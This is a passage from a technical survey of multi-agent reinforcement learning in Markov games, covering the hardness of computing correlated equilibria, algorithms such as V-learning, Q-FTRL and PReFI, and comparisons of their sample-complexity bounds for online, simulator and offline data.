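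These predictions soon become accurate. The correct policy starts with weight 1/T, so over the whole episode the logarithm of the probability that the player assigned to the opponent's actions is at most ln(T) below what the correct policy would have assigned. This limits the sum of the squared prediction errors to ln(T) on average, so the average error per round is at most

√(ln(T) / N)

For a million policies and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.037. The player therefore gains almost as much as if it had known the opponent's strategy from the start. The opponent can't react, because its Markov policy doesn't remember earlier rounds. At least one of the two players would gain a lot by deviating like this, so the mixture is not a CCE.

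The theorem's constants are large. It requires an episode of more than 350,000 steps to extract an equilibrium with error 0.1 from a million policies. The theorem shows how the difficulty grows, but not that any particular short game is hard.

If policies can have memory, the players can punish a deviation in later rounds, and the argument fails. Foster, Golowich and Kakade therefore add a "kibitzer", a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. In each round, the kibitzer picks one player and recommends an action. It gains whatever that player would have gained by following the advice, and the player loses the same amount. A player can avoid these losses by responding well to the others, so the kibitzer can't gain much in equilibrium. But if the players were usually far from a Nash equilibrium, the kibitzer could learn which policy they were repeating and gain from it. The others can't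 punish the kibitzer, because it can always find advice that doesn't make it lose.

This addition raises the number of players from two to three. The case of two players with memory is open, and there is reason to doubt that the same approach would work, because an efficient algorithm already exists for Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make the problem hard enough. The proof of the statistical result starts from an m-player game that takes exponentially many payoff queries to solve, instead of a two-player game that takes too much computing time.

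### Why V-learning doesn't contradict this

V-learning is efficient, and its players follow product Markov policies during training. So if PPAD problems have no efficient algorithm, at least one player must have high regret during training in some games. The output policy is still a CCE because it isn't a mixture of a small number of policies.

At every step of the output policy, the players redraw which past visit to repeat. They could make all these draws in advance by choosing a starting episode and then deciding, for every step, state and episode, which earlier visit to continue from. Each complete set of choices is one product policy, and there are up to K^(K · H · S + 1) of them after K training episodes. For three episodes at the junction, this is 3^13, or about 1.6 million. For K = 10^8, H = 10 and S = 100, the count has 800 billion digits. The deviating player from the proof would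 have far too many policies to tell apart within one episode. Even if it identifies the visit that the others are repeating, they draw another one at the next step.

Players with a common seed during training can also achieve low regret. They train with V-learning for the first T^(2/3) episodes and play the output policy in the rest. Ignoring factors of H, S and A_max, training adds at most T^(2/3) to the regret. The output policy's error is about the inverse square root of the number of training episodes, or T^(−1/3), so the remaining episodes add about another T^(2/3). The average regret therefore falls to zero as T grows. With SPoCMAR, the same method gives a regret of T^(3/4). So the hardness results depend on the players having no shared randomness while they play.

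### Competing only with Markov policies

A natural compromise is to measure regret only against Markov policies. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for this that needs neither communication nor a common seed. If every player uses it and sees the exact Q-values of their own actions after each episode, each player's swap regret over T episodes is on the order of T^(3/4). If players see only the losses they incur, and every state is reachable often enough, the bound is T^(8/9). Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes 10^4 episodes in the first case and 10^9 in the second.

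The algorithm relies on all the players changing their policies slowly. A player's regret is a sum of regrets at the individual states, each weighted by how often the alternative policy would have reached that state. V-learning's bandits also have to keep a weighted regret low, but there the player knows the weights. Here the weights depend on the other players' current policies, which the player can't see. If the policies change slowly, the weights do too, and an algorithm that adapts well enough can keep the weighted regret low without knowing them.

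It's unclear how much of this result still holds for general Markov games. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the paper and say its guarantee covers only games where players affect one another's losses but not the transitions. They also list efficient independent learning against Markov deviations as an open problem. The narrower case is much easier, and Erez and colleagues had already obtained a regret of order log(T) for it when players see their exact Q-values.

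Even the broader guarantee wouldn't conflict with the hardness results, because those results include deviations that use memory. In the two-step example above, the guarantee wouldn't help player 1, because all Markov policies give player 1 the same payoff.

### Stationary policies in discounted games

A discounted game has no last step, so a Markov policy that depends on the step would need an infinite table. A stationary policy needs only one entry for each state and joint action. With a single player, there is always an optimal policy that is stationary, and it is easy to compute. Stationary equilibria also exist in discounted games with several players, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that even finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard. This holds for two players, a constant discount factor γ and a constant error ε. In a one-shot game, by contrast, a linear program finds an exact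 CCE.

The hardness result has two versions, one for perfect CCE and one for a weaker notion. In a perfect CCE, no player can gain much by deviating from any starting state. The weaker notion requires this only for the game's own distribution of starting states. For a constant error, the hardness of the weaker notion depends on an additional conjecture, "PCP for PPAD".

The hard games are turn-based, so only one player's action matters in each state. Correlating the players' actions therefore has no benefit, and the players can follow their own parts of a CCE independently and get a Nash equilibrium. If a turn-based game has a last step, one can solve it by working backwards from that step and choosing the better action for the player whose turn it is. A game without a last step can return to the same state, so a player's best action there depends on what the same policy will do later. The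 proof uses such loops to encode a circuit. The probability of an action represents a value in the circuit, and the players' incentives make these values obey the logic gates.

This limit is purely computational, and one can avoid it by letting the policy depend on the step. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps contribute less than 1% of the largest possible total, so one can work backwards from step 44 and play arbitrarily afterwards. This policy takes 44 tables instead of one, which is usually manageable.

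Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, extend the hardness result to games in which a single player controls all the transitions. There was some hope that these games would be easier, because their CCE don't generally reduce to Nash equilibria. In fact, efficient methods exist for the single-controller games where they do. But finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-complete even if both players have only two actions. The proof again encodes a circuit, with a state for each of its values:

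- The second player earns 1 whenever its action matches the controller's. If the controller almost always picks one action, the second player must mostly copy it, since it could otherwise gain by always playing that action.
- The controller's own immediate reward depends mainly on the second player's action, so the controller cares mostly about where its action leads. The values of the next states push it towards the output that the logic gate requires.

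This works only if both players affect the rewards. If only the second player affects them, one can find that player's best action in each state and then solve a single-player problem for the controller.

Farina and colleagues also note that players can efficiently achieve low regret against stationary policies in single-controller games. Averaging the players' episodes gives a mixture of stationary policies, and the players use one common seed at the start to choose from it. This mixture is not a stationary Markov CCE, because the seed links the players' behaviour in different states. The hardness comes from requiring both fresh randomness at every step and a rule that never changes.

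### Learning independently with discounting

Yorulmaz and colleagues study players who have no common seed, cannot communicate and must compete with policies that have a memory. In a game with H steps, their algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in H. Each player adjusts its action probabilities at every state by optimistic mirror descent, with a step size of

η_h = η_0 · T^(−(3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1))

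at step h, where η_0 is a constant. Players learn slowly at the early steps and quickly at the late ones. For H = 2 and T = 10^7, the step size is 0.0001 · η_0 at the first step and 0.1 · η_0 at the second. The reason is similar to the one in Erez and colleagues' work. How often a deviating player would reach a particular history depends on the others' behaviour at earlier steps. If that behaviour changes slowly, later steps have stable weights.

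If all players use the algorithm, their average regret falls as T^(−3/(3H + 1)). Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 200 episodes for H = 2, but 2 · 10^10 for H = 10 and 2 · 10^20 for H = 20. This is compatible with the results of Foster, Golowich and Kakade, which rule out only sequences that are not exponentially long.

Discounting helps because only the first steps matter much. For a fixed γ, the number of relevant steps grows with log(1/ε), so the number of episodes grows roughly as (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)). This growth is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial. The number of episodes also depends heavily on γ. For ε = 0.1, the algorithm considers 6 steps if γ = 0.5 and 51 steps if γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, it needs more than 10^51 episodes, even ignoring constants.

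These numbers assume that players see their exact Q-values. If they see only their own losses, they keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes and use that block to estimate the Q-values. This adds a polynomial factor and requires every state to be reachable with some minimum probability, which removes the exploration problem that V-learning's bonuses address. In simulations of four small games, the players' possible gains from deviating decreased under both kinds of feedback. In these games, the players reached every state with a probability of at least 0.05 whatever they did.

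A matching hardness result suggests that a polynomial bound is impossible. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that, for any fixed γ, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a CCE that mixes polynomially many product Markov policies and has an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. The proof again repeats a one-shot game, but the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with that game's number of actions n. This is enough rounds to tell polynomially many policies apart, and it keeps the last round's payoffs only polynomially smaller than the first round's.

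The repeated game gives a Nash equilibrium with a constant error, so the proof needs an assumption under which even that is hard to find. This assumption is the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD", which states that the path problem described above takes exponential time. Finding a constant-error Nash equilibrium then takes roughly n^(log n) time, which is also quasi-polynomial. The result is a lower bound on computing time, so it doesn't rule out a method that needs few samples but much computation. Yorulmaz and colleagues leave open whether players could learn efficiently with shared information weaker than a common seed.

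## Sample counts compared for online play, simulators and fixed data

A bound without the product of the action counts can still be larger than one with it. V-learning's bound avoids the product but has two more factors of H than that of Nash-VI, a joint-action method, so Nash-VI has the better guarantee for two players with few actions. The comparison also depends on whether the data come from playing the game, a simulator or a fixed set of records.

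### Online play

In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning needs H^5 · S · A_max / ε² episodes and Nash-VI needs H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε². Since A_1 · A_2 is the larger count times the smaller one, the ratio of the two bounds is

V-learning / Nash-VI = H² / min(A_1, A_2)

V-learning therefore has the smaller bound only if both players have more than H² actions. For H = 10 that means more than 100 actions each, and for H = 100 more than 10,000. With H = 10, the numbers of episodes, each still to be divided by ε², are:

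| Game | Actions per player | V-learning | Nash-VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| two players, zero-sum | 10 | 10^6 · S | 10^5 · S |
| two players, zero-sum | 100 | 10^7 · S | 10^7 · S |
| two players, zero-sum | 1,000 | 10^8 · S | 10^9 · S |
| three players, any rewards | 10 | 10^6 · S | 10^7 · S² |
| ten players, any rewards | 10 | 10^6 · S | 10^14 · S² |

Liu and colleagues put the threshold at H³ actions because they compared Nash-VI with the early version of V-learning, whose bound had a factor of H⁶.

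The comparison changes quickly with more players or arbitrary rewards, because the many-player version of Nash-VI needs H^4 · S² · A_1 · ... · A_m / ε² episodes. Even for two players with arbitrary rewards, ten actions each and H = 10, V-learning has the smaller bound for a CCE in any game with more than one state. With ten players, V-learning's bound for a CE rises to 10^7 · S / ε², still far below Nash-VI's 10^14 · S² / ε². Unlike V-learning, Nash-VI can also find a Nash equilibrium of a ten-player game.

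These ratios leave out constants and logarithms, which can easily exceed a factor of ten. For example, Jin and colleagues' bound on weighted regret has a leading constant of 10. The number of episodes grows with the square of the bonus, so this constant alone contributes a factor of 100.

The comparison for two players also assumes a small ε, because it ignores the second term in Nash-VI's full bound, H^3 · S² · A_1 · A_2 / ε. With ten actions each, H = 10, S = 100 and ε = 1, this term is 10^9, while V-learning's bound is 10^8. For a game of this size, Nash-VI's bound is smaller than V-learning's only if ε is below about 0.09. All of these bounds are guarantees for the worst game of a given size, so either algorithm may need far fewer episodes on a particular game.

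Another advantage of Nash-VI in two-player zero-sum games is a guarantee on how well the players do while they learn. Liu and colleagues measure how much the two players could have gained in each episode by deviating from the policies they were using. They show that the sum over all episodes grows only as √T, where T is the total number of steps played, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. For V-learning, they list only a guarantee on the mixture assembled after training. The difference matters if the training episodes have real consequences, but not if the players train in a computer game where the score is unimportant.

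### Q-FTRL

Li and colleagues use a simulator in an algorithm called Q-FTRL, which removes both of V-learning's extra factors of H.

Like SPoCMAR and PReBO, Q-FTRL learns backwards from the last step, but it needs no earlier policies to reach a state. At each step it runs K rounds. In round k, player i goes through every state s and every one of its own actions b:

1. Draw an action for each of the other players from that player's current policy at s.
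2. Call the simulator with b and the drawn actions. This gives a reward r and a next state s', from which the player computes q_k(s, b) = r + V_i(s', h+1).
3. Update a running average: Q(s, b) ← (1 − α_k) · Q(s, b) + α_k · q_k(s, b).
4. After doing this for all its actions, make the new probability of each action b proportional to exp(η_{k+1} · Q(s, b)).

The fourth operation is follow-the-regularized-leader with the same exponential weights as in EXP3. But the player tries all its actions in every round, so it doesn't need importance weighting, and K depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm.

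After K rounds, the player sets

V_i(s, h) = min{ Σ_k w_K(k) · Σ_b π_i^k(b | s) · q_k(s, b) + bonus, H + 1 − h }

where π_i^k is its policy in round k and the weights w_K(k) follow from the learning rates α_k as in V-learning. To run the result, the players use a common random number to pick a round k with probability w_K(k), and each draws its own action from its policy in that round. They pick a new round at every step, so the output is a Markov policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can simply average its own policies with these weights and play without a common random number.

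In the junction example at step 2, the road is open and both drivers start at 50:50 between "go" and "stop". If the draw for driver 2 is "stop" when driver 1's "go" is sampled, that sample is q = 1. If the draw for driver 1 is "go" when driver 2's "go" is sampled, that sample is q = 0. Stopping gives either driver 0.5. In the first round α_1 = 1, so Q equals these samples. If K = 1,000, then η_2 = √(ln(1000)/2) = 1.86, and the probability of going becomes 0.72 for driver 1 and 0.28 for driver 2.

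This round takes four simulator calls at the open state, as many as there are joint actions. Ten drivers would need 20 calls but have 1,024 joint actions. The number of calls grows with the sum of the action counts because the players can't share samples. In driver 1's calls, driver 1's action is fixed in advance instead of drawn from its policy, so driver 2 can't use these calls to learn what to expect from driver 1.

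### The variance-based bonus

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bonus at a state is

bonus = (1/√(K · H)) · Σ_k w_K(k) · (Var_k + H)

where Var_k is the variance of q_k(s, b) when the player draws b from its policy in round k.

This form looks odd, since an average of K samples with variance Var is typically off by √(Var/K). But √(Var · H) is never more than (Var + H)/2, so

√(Var/K) ≤ (Var + H) / (2 · √(K · H))

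The right side is larger, but it is much easier to add up over an episode, because it contains the variance itself instead of its square root. As in the analysis of Nash-VI, the variances at the H steps add up to at most about H². The bonuses therefore add up to about

(H² + H · H) / √(K · H) = 2 · √(H^3 / K)

which falls to ε once K is about H^3/ε². With a bonus of H/√K at every step, which allows for the full range of values, the sum would be H²/√K and the players would need K = H^4/ε² rounds.

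The regret of the exponential weights must also shrink with the variance, or the bonus would be too small to cover the regret. Earlier bounds typically used the square of the largest loss, so Li and colleagues prove one that uses the variance.

V-learning's other extra factor of H comes from favouring recent visits. Q-FTRL avoids it because it has already fixed the values of the next states. It still gives later rounds more weight, but it effectively uses the last K/log(K) rounds, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the sample count.

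Each round takes S · (A_1 + ... + A_m) calls at each of the H steps. Multiplying by K = H^3/ε² gives

H^4 · S · (A_1 + ... + A_m) / ε² transitions

or as many transitions as there are in H^3 · S · (A_1 + ... + A_m) / ε² episodes. The result is a CCE for any number of players and a Nash equilibrium for two-player zero-sum games.

For ten players with ten actions each, H = 10, S = 100 and ε = 1, Q-FTRL needs 10^8 transitions, as many as in 10^7 episodes. V-learning needs 10^8 episodes for the same game, and PReBO, which like Q-FTRL returns a Markov policy, needs 10^11. Storing Q-FTRL's output takes about 10^8 numbers, one for each transition. Q-FTRL's savings in samples require a simulator that can start from any state, which is possible for a board game or video game but usually not for a group of physical robots.

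### Joint-action methods with a simulator

For the joint-action method that samples every cell equally often, Chen and colleagues report that about H^3/ε² calls per cell are enough for a Nash equilibrium or a CCE, provided that ε is at most √H. The total is

H^4 · S · A_1 · ... · A_m / ε² transitions

This bound has the same factors of H and S as Q-FTRL's, so there is no longer a threshold of H² actions. The sum of the action counts is at most their product if every player has at least two actions.

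For two-player zero-sum games, the joint-action bound is H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 / ε² episodes, the same as Nash-VI's main term. A simulator therefore hardly improves the joint-action guarantee in these games, except for the second term when ε is large. For decoupled learning, a simulator reduces the bound by up to a factor of H².

However, Q-FTRL's players use the rewards to choose their actions, so they need new samples for every new reward function.

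### How close this is to the minimum

Chen and colleagues' lower bound, on the order of H^4 · S · A_max / ε² transitions, applies to both Nash equilibria and CCE, even if the learner can use the rewards while sampling.

A rough calculation explains the powers of H. If the variances over an episode add up to H², the next state's value has a variance of about H at a typical step, so its standard deviation is about √H. An action that is worse by ε/H at every step costs ε over the episode. Detecting a difference of ε/H against noise of size √H takes about H / (ε/H)² = H^3/ε² samples. There are H · S · A_max combinations of step, state and action to check, so the total is about H^4 · S · A_max / ε² samples.

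For two players, A_1 + A_2 is at most twice A_max, so Q-FTRL is optimal up to constants and logarithms. With m players, its bound exceeds the lower bound by at most a factor of m.

In a November 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether an algorithm can close this gap. They conjecture that the lower bound is tight, since V-learning's sample count already depends on the action counts only through A_max, though it has more factors of H.

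The closest result so far also dates from November 2026. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mainly studies games whose transition probabilities are uncertain, but a remark covers ordinary games too. The method works backwards like Q-FTRL. In each round, however, all the players draw their actions from their current policies, and the learner calls the simulator just once at that state. Every player uses the same next state to compute its own loss and passes that loss to EXP3-IX. One sample thus serves everyone, as in bandit learning in a one-shot game, and the bound becomes

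H^5 · S · A_max / ε² transitions

This is a factor of H better than V-learning but a factor of H above the lower bound, because the analysis allows for the full range of values at every step. Wang's method has a smaller bound than Q-FTRL if the sum of the action counts is more than H times their maximum, which means more than H players if all have the same number of actions. With H = 10 and 100 players with ten actions each, the bounds are 10^7 · S / ε² transitions for Q-FTRL and 10^6 · S / ε² for Wang's method, and the lower bound is 10^5 · S / ε².

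Closing the gap would presumably require a bandit algorithm with a variance-based regret bound, so that the players can share samples and still use a bonus like Q-FTRL's. No one appears to have done this yet.

Wang also gives explicit constants, so we can compare the full guarantee with the simplified formula. For ten players with ten actions each, H = 10, S = 100, ε = 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives 10^8 transitions. The full guarantee, with all its constants and logarithms, requires about 6.5 · 10^11, or 6,500 times as many.

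### Why fixed data must cover every deviation

Sometimes the learner can't collect data and has only records of past play. With a single player, it's enough for the records to cover a good policy. The learner can be pessimistic and subtract a bonus from every estimate, so that it avoids actions it knows little about.

In a game, records of equilibrium play are not enough to learn the equilibrium. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows this with two one-shot games. Player 1 picks the row and wants a high number, and player 2 picks the column and wants a low one.

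| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 in game A, 1 in game B | 0.75 |

In game A, column 1 is always better for player 2, and player 1's best reply is row 1. In game B, row 2 is always better for player 1, and player 2's best reply is column 2. Suppose the records contain plenty of data on every joint action except (row 2, column 1). They cover the equilibrium of each game but look the same for both.

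More data of this kind doesn't help. If each player plays its two actions with equal probability, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to 0.25 in either game. No other choice does better in both games, because the totals for game A and game B always sum to at least 0.5.

The missing joint action is one that player 1 could reach by deviating alone in game A, and player 2 in game B. To recognise an equilibrium, the learner has to know what each player would get from every deviation while the others keep their strategies. Cui and Du prove that covering all these unilateral deviations is sufficient for two-player zero-sum games, and that no weaker coverage condition is sufficient. The records don't have to cover joint actions in which both players deviate.

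A coverage coefficient C measures how well the records cover deviations by one player. For each deviation, every combination of step, state and joint action has a ratio of how often it would occur to how often it occurs in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If some deviation would always lead to a joint action that makes up 1% of the records at that step, C is at least 100.

Cui and Du's method for two-player zero-sum games, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration (PNVI), estimates every cell separately and needs H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 · C / ε² recorded episodes.

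### A bonus for strategies instead of cells

Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, replaced the product with the sum by changing the bonus. PNVI's approach corresponds to giving each cell its own bonus and averaging these under the joint policy π:

cell by cell: H · Σ_a π(a | s) / √n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of records of joint action a in state s at that step. But if the players mix over many joint actions, only the error in the average matters. Some cells' estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The new bonus takes this into account:

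strategy-wise: H · √( L · Σ_a π(a | s)² / n(s, a) )

The factor L appears because the bound has to hold for all strategies at once. It is the logarithm of the number of noticeably different strategies. Player i's strategy at a state consists of A_i probabilities, so the number of different strategies grows exponentially with A_1 + A_2, which makes L about A_1 + A_2.

Suppose two players each mix uniformly over ten actions, and the data contain 100 records of each of the 100 joint actions. The cell-by-cell bonus is H/√100 = 0.1 · H, and the strategy-wise bonus is H · √(20 · 0.0001) = 0.045 · H. If each player has 100 actions instead, with still 100 records per joint action, the cell-by-cell bonus stays at 0.1 · H while the strategy-wise bonus falls to 0.014 · H.

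If both players always choose one action, there is nothing to average, and the strategy-wise bonus is larger by a factor of √L. Considering only deterministic strategies avoids this extra factor if the equilibrium is known to be deterministic. Turn-based games always have a deterministic equilibrium, and with this restriction the bound depends on the action counts only through C and logarithms.

For two-player zero-sum games, the algorithm works backwards through the estimated game. At each state, player 1 chooses the strategy with the best worst case after subtracting the bonus, and player 2 does the same from its own side. The shape of the bonus makes this a convex optimization problem, which gradient descent solves efficiently. The players then need

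H^4 · S · (A_1 + A_2) · C / ε² recorded episodes

This bound has one more factor of H than PNVI's, so again the sum isn't always better. With equal action counts, the new bound is smaller only if each player has more than 2H actions. For H = 10 and ten actions each, it is twice as large as PNVI's. Cui and Du expect a variance-based bonus to remove the extra factor of H.

### Nash equilibria of many-player games from fixed data

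Cui and Du also extend the method to Nash equilibria with any number of players and arbitrary rewards. For every candidate joint policy, the learner computes an optimistic estimate of what each player could earn by deviating and a pessimistic estimate of what it earns by following the policy. The sum of the differences is an upper bound on the players' total gain from deviating, and the learner picks the policy with the smallest sum. Their theorem implies a bound of

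m² · H^4 · S² · (A_1 + ... + A_m) · C / ε² recorded episodes

The second factor of S arises because the next states have different values under every candidate policy. Searching over the candidates can take exponential time.

This is consistent with the exponential lower bounds for learning a Nash equilibrium with many players, because the product of the action counts can reappear in C. In a game with ten players, ten actions each and a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, there are 91 joint actions in which at most one player deviates. If the records at the initial state contain only these, in equal shares, C can be as low as 91. If they contain all joint actions equally often, C is at least 10^10. With H = 10, the bound is then about 10^10 · S² / ε² episodes in the first case and 10^18 · S² / ε² in the second. The second figure is 10,000 times the bound for Nash-VI with online play.

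The small bound for the first data set is possible because the learner can tell from the records roughly where the equilibrium is. A learner that starts without records doesn't have this information. Records of all joint actions are much more useful if the players mix uniformly in equilibrium. In a one-shot game, C is then only 10.

### All the bounds in one table

The table gives every bound in episodes, converting simulator counts from transitions by dividing by H. It omits the factor of 1/ε² that every bound shares, as well as constants, logarithms and terms that matter only at large ε. Π stands for the product A_1 · ... · A_m and Σ for the sum A_1 + ... + A_m.

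| Method | Equilibrium | Data | Bound | Output policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI | Nash, two-player zero-sum | online play | H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 | Markov, independent |
| Nash-VI for many players | Nash, CE or CCE | online play | H^4 · S² · Π | Markov |
| V-learning | CCE, or Nash in two-player zero-sum games | online play | H^5 · S · A_max | depends on history (Markov in the monotonic zero-sum version) |
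| V-learning with swap regret | CE | online play | H^5 · S · A_max² | depends on history |
| PReBO and AVLPR | CCE | online play | H^6 · S² · A_max | Markov |
| Equal sampling of all cells | Nash or CCE | simulator | H^3 · S · Π | Markov |
| Q-FTRL | CCE, or Nash in two-player zero-sum games | simulator | H^3 · S · Σ | Markov |
| Wang's shared samples | CCE | simulator | H^4 · S · A_max | Markov |
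| PNVI | Nash, two-player zero-sum | fixed records | H^3 · S · A_1 · A_2 · C | Markov, independent |
| Strategy-wise bonus | Nash, two-player zero-sum | fixed records | H^4 · S · (A_1 + A_2) · C | Markov, independent |
| Strategy-wise bonus for many players | Nash | fixed records | m² · H^4 · S² · Σ · C | Markov, independent |

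## Large state spaces and neural networks

All the methods so far keep a separate estimate for every state, so the data they need grows with S. In many games S is far too large for this. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 or about 10^172 arrangements. A learner will never see most of them, so it has to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. The usual way is function approximation, which replaces the table of values with a formula that has adjustable parameters. The formula can be a weighted sum or a neural network. With a poor choice, the data needed again grows with the product of the action counts.

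### Joint features and individual features

In a linear model, the designer supplies d features, which are numbers describing a state and a joint action, and the learner finds a weight for each one:

Q_i(s, a, h) = φ(s, a) · θ = φ_1(s, a) · θ_1 + ... + φ_d(s, a) · θ_d

The sample count then depends on d instead of S. For two-player zero-sum games, Cui and colleagues list a bound from 2020 of H^4 · d^3 / ε² episodes. But if the designer knows nothing about how the joint actions are related, each one needs its own feature in each state, so d = S · A_1 · ... · A_m. Ten players with ten actions each need 10^10 features per state. A game with a simple structure needs far fewer. For example, if the rewards and transition probabilities are sums of terms that each involve only two players, 4,500 features per state are enough, because there are 45 pairs of players and each pair has 100 pairs of actions.

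Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) still use joint features in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They estimate action values for joint actions and look for a smoothed equilibrium, in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best one. A small change in the estimated payoffs changes this equilibrium only slightly, whereas it can make a Nash equilibrium jump. The regret bound still grows with d, so the method avoids the product of action counts only if a few joint features describe the game.

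In 2023, Cui and colleagues and Wang and colleagues independently proposed giving each player its own features φ_i(s, a_i), which depend only on the state and that player's action. Suppose the other players follow π_-i, and a function V says how much player i can expect from the next state onwards. The value of player i's own action is then

Q_i(s, a_i, h) = E[ r_i(s, a_i, a_-i, h) + V(s', h+1) ]

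where E averages over the other players' actions a_-i, drawn from π_-i, and over the next state s'. A game is an independent linear Markov game if, for every player i, step h, function V and policy π_-i in some set Π, there are weights θ such that

Q_i(s, a_i, h) = φ_i(s, a_i) · θ for all s and a_i

The features are fixed, but the weights may depend on h, V and π_-i. From here on, d is the largest number of features any player has.

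A game with a table of states is the special case with one feature for each pair of a state and a player's own action, so d = S · A_max. With ten players and ten actions each, that is 10 features per state, instead of 10^10 for joint actions. If the designer can sort the states into 100 groups whose members behave alike, d is 100 · A_max however many states there are.

In a congestion game, a route is a set of connections, so with 50 connections there can be up to 2^50 routes. But the value of a route is the sum of the player's expected payoffs on its connections, so 50 features are enough, one per connection. The weight of each connection reflects how crowded it is on average, given how the other players choose their routes.

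### Which policies the formula must cover

The set Π in the definition matters because a game in which the linear formula holds for all policies of the other players is "essentially tabular", as Wang and colleagues prove.

The argument compares two policies π_-i that differ only in one state s*. Their weight vectors must give the same action values in all other states, so the difference between the vectors is orthogonal to the features of those states. If the others' choice at s* affects the next state, some function V makes the action values at s* differ. Some feature vector at s* is then not orthogonal to this difference, so it is not a linear combination of the other states' features. In d dimensions, at most d states can have such a vector.

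Summing over the players gives at most m · d states in which any player's action affects the next state. With ten players and 1,000 features, that is at most 10,000 states. The game may have many more, but the players' actions don't affect the transitions from those.

Wang and colleagues therefore require the formula to hold only for policies that choose the action with the largest φ_i(s, a_i) · w for some weights w. Cui and colleagues require it for the policies that their algorithm evaluates while it runs. These policies have a more complicated form, and a designer can hardly check the condition in advance. However, Cui and colleagues' guarantee allows for imperfect features. If the formula is off by a total of ν over an episode, the result is an (ε + 4ν)-approximate CCE.

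*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) uses individual features for games with uncertain transitions, but assumes linearity for every joint policy. Wang and colleagues' argument seems to apply to these games too, which would mean that actions affect the transitions in only a few states.

### Replaying policies instead of data

V-learning doesn't carry over directly to this setting. It runs a separate bandit for each state, but in a huge game the learner never visits most states. If states share weights, an update after a visit to one state also changes the estimates for others.

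The weights also depend on the other players' policies and on the estimates for later states, so they change as those do during learning.

Many single-agent methods use experience replay, storing old data and training on it repeatedly. In a game, old data describes how the other players used to behave. Policy replay stores the old policies instead. The players run them again to reach a variety of states, but collect new data there while the other players act as they do now. PReBO, the algorithm for Markov CCE described earlier, uses the same idea with a table of states.

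Wang and colleagues call their algorithm V-Learning with Policy Replay. With linear features, an iteration works as follows:

1. Freeze all the joint policies learned so far. To collect data at step h, the players pick one of them at random and follow it for the first h − 1 steps.
2. Start at the last step, h = H. In each round, the players take turns to collect data. When it is player i's turn, it picks its action at step h uniformly at random while the others use their current policies for that step. Player i records the features of its action together with r_i + V_i(s', h+1).
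3. Each player uses its new data to update its policy for step h with a low-regret algorithm. After enough rounds, the average of these policies is the new joint policy for step h.
4. Collect more data under this joint policy and fit V_i at step h by linear regression, with a bonus for uncertainty.
5. Continue with step h − 1, and so on down to step 1. Add the finished policy to the list.

While the players learn at step h, only the others' behaviour at that step still changes, which the low-regret algorithm can handle. The algorithm must keep regret low in every state at once, including states without any data. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the estimated weights and then pick the action that is best under the noisy weights. The same weights define the policy in all states, so the regret bound doesn't grow with the number of states.

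In the accelerated version, AVLPR, which switches policies rarely, the players need

d^4 · H^6 · m² · A_max^5 / ε² episodes

The factor A_max^5 comes from choosing actions uniformly at random in the second operation. With ten actions, it is 100,000.

### PReFI

The algorithm of Cui and colleagues, PReFI, avoids that factor. When player i collects data at step h, it follows the replayed policy there too, instead of acting at random. From the records it then computes the weights

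θ = the vector that minimizes Σ ( φ_i(s, a_i) · θ − r_i − V_up(s', h+1) )²

and an optimistic value for each of its own actions:

Q_up(s, a_i, h) = φ_i(s, a_i) · θ + β · √( φ_i(s, a_i)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ_i(s, a_i) )

Here Λ is the sum of the matrices φ_i φ_iᵀ over all the records, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and β is a constant. The square root is large if few records have similar features. With one feature for each state and action, the square root is about 1/√n after n visits to that state and action, so the formula gives the same kind of bonus as Nash-VI's.

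The regression estimates the value of each of player i's actions in every state, including actions the player did not try. The player can therefore use exponential weights with full feedback, which don't need importance weighting. This matters because no suitable bandit algorithm for linear features was available. The players can do without one because they control one another's behaviour during learning, so they can hold their policies fixed for as many episodes as accurate estimates require.

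But this is also expensive. Each of about 1/ε² rounds of learning needs its own data set of about 1/ε² episodes. The bound is

m^4 · H^10 · d^4 / ε^4 episodes

A CE adds another factor of A_max. PReFI also switches policies only about m · H · d times, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each player tracks how much new information the current policy adds to its own features, and a player that has seen enough must tell the others. Cui and colleagues also give a version without messages, but it needs more episodes.

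The same features help in potential games. Cui and colleagues adapt Nash-CA, in which players take turns improving, and get a bound of m² · F² / ε³ rounds for congestion games with m players and F connections. For 20 players, 50 connections and ε = 0.1, the bound is a billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound for decentralized learners, m^12 · F^6 / ε^6, is more than 10^31 rounds.

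### Better bounds

For a while, players had to choose between a factor of 1/ε^4 and a factor of A_max^5. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* removed both in 2024, with a bound of

m^4 · d^5 · H^6 / ε² episodes

apart from constants and logarithms, including a factor of log S.
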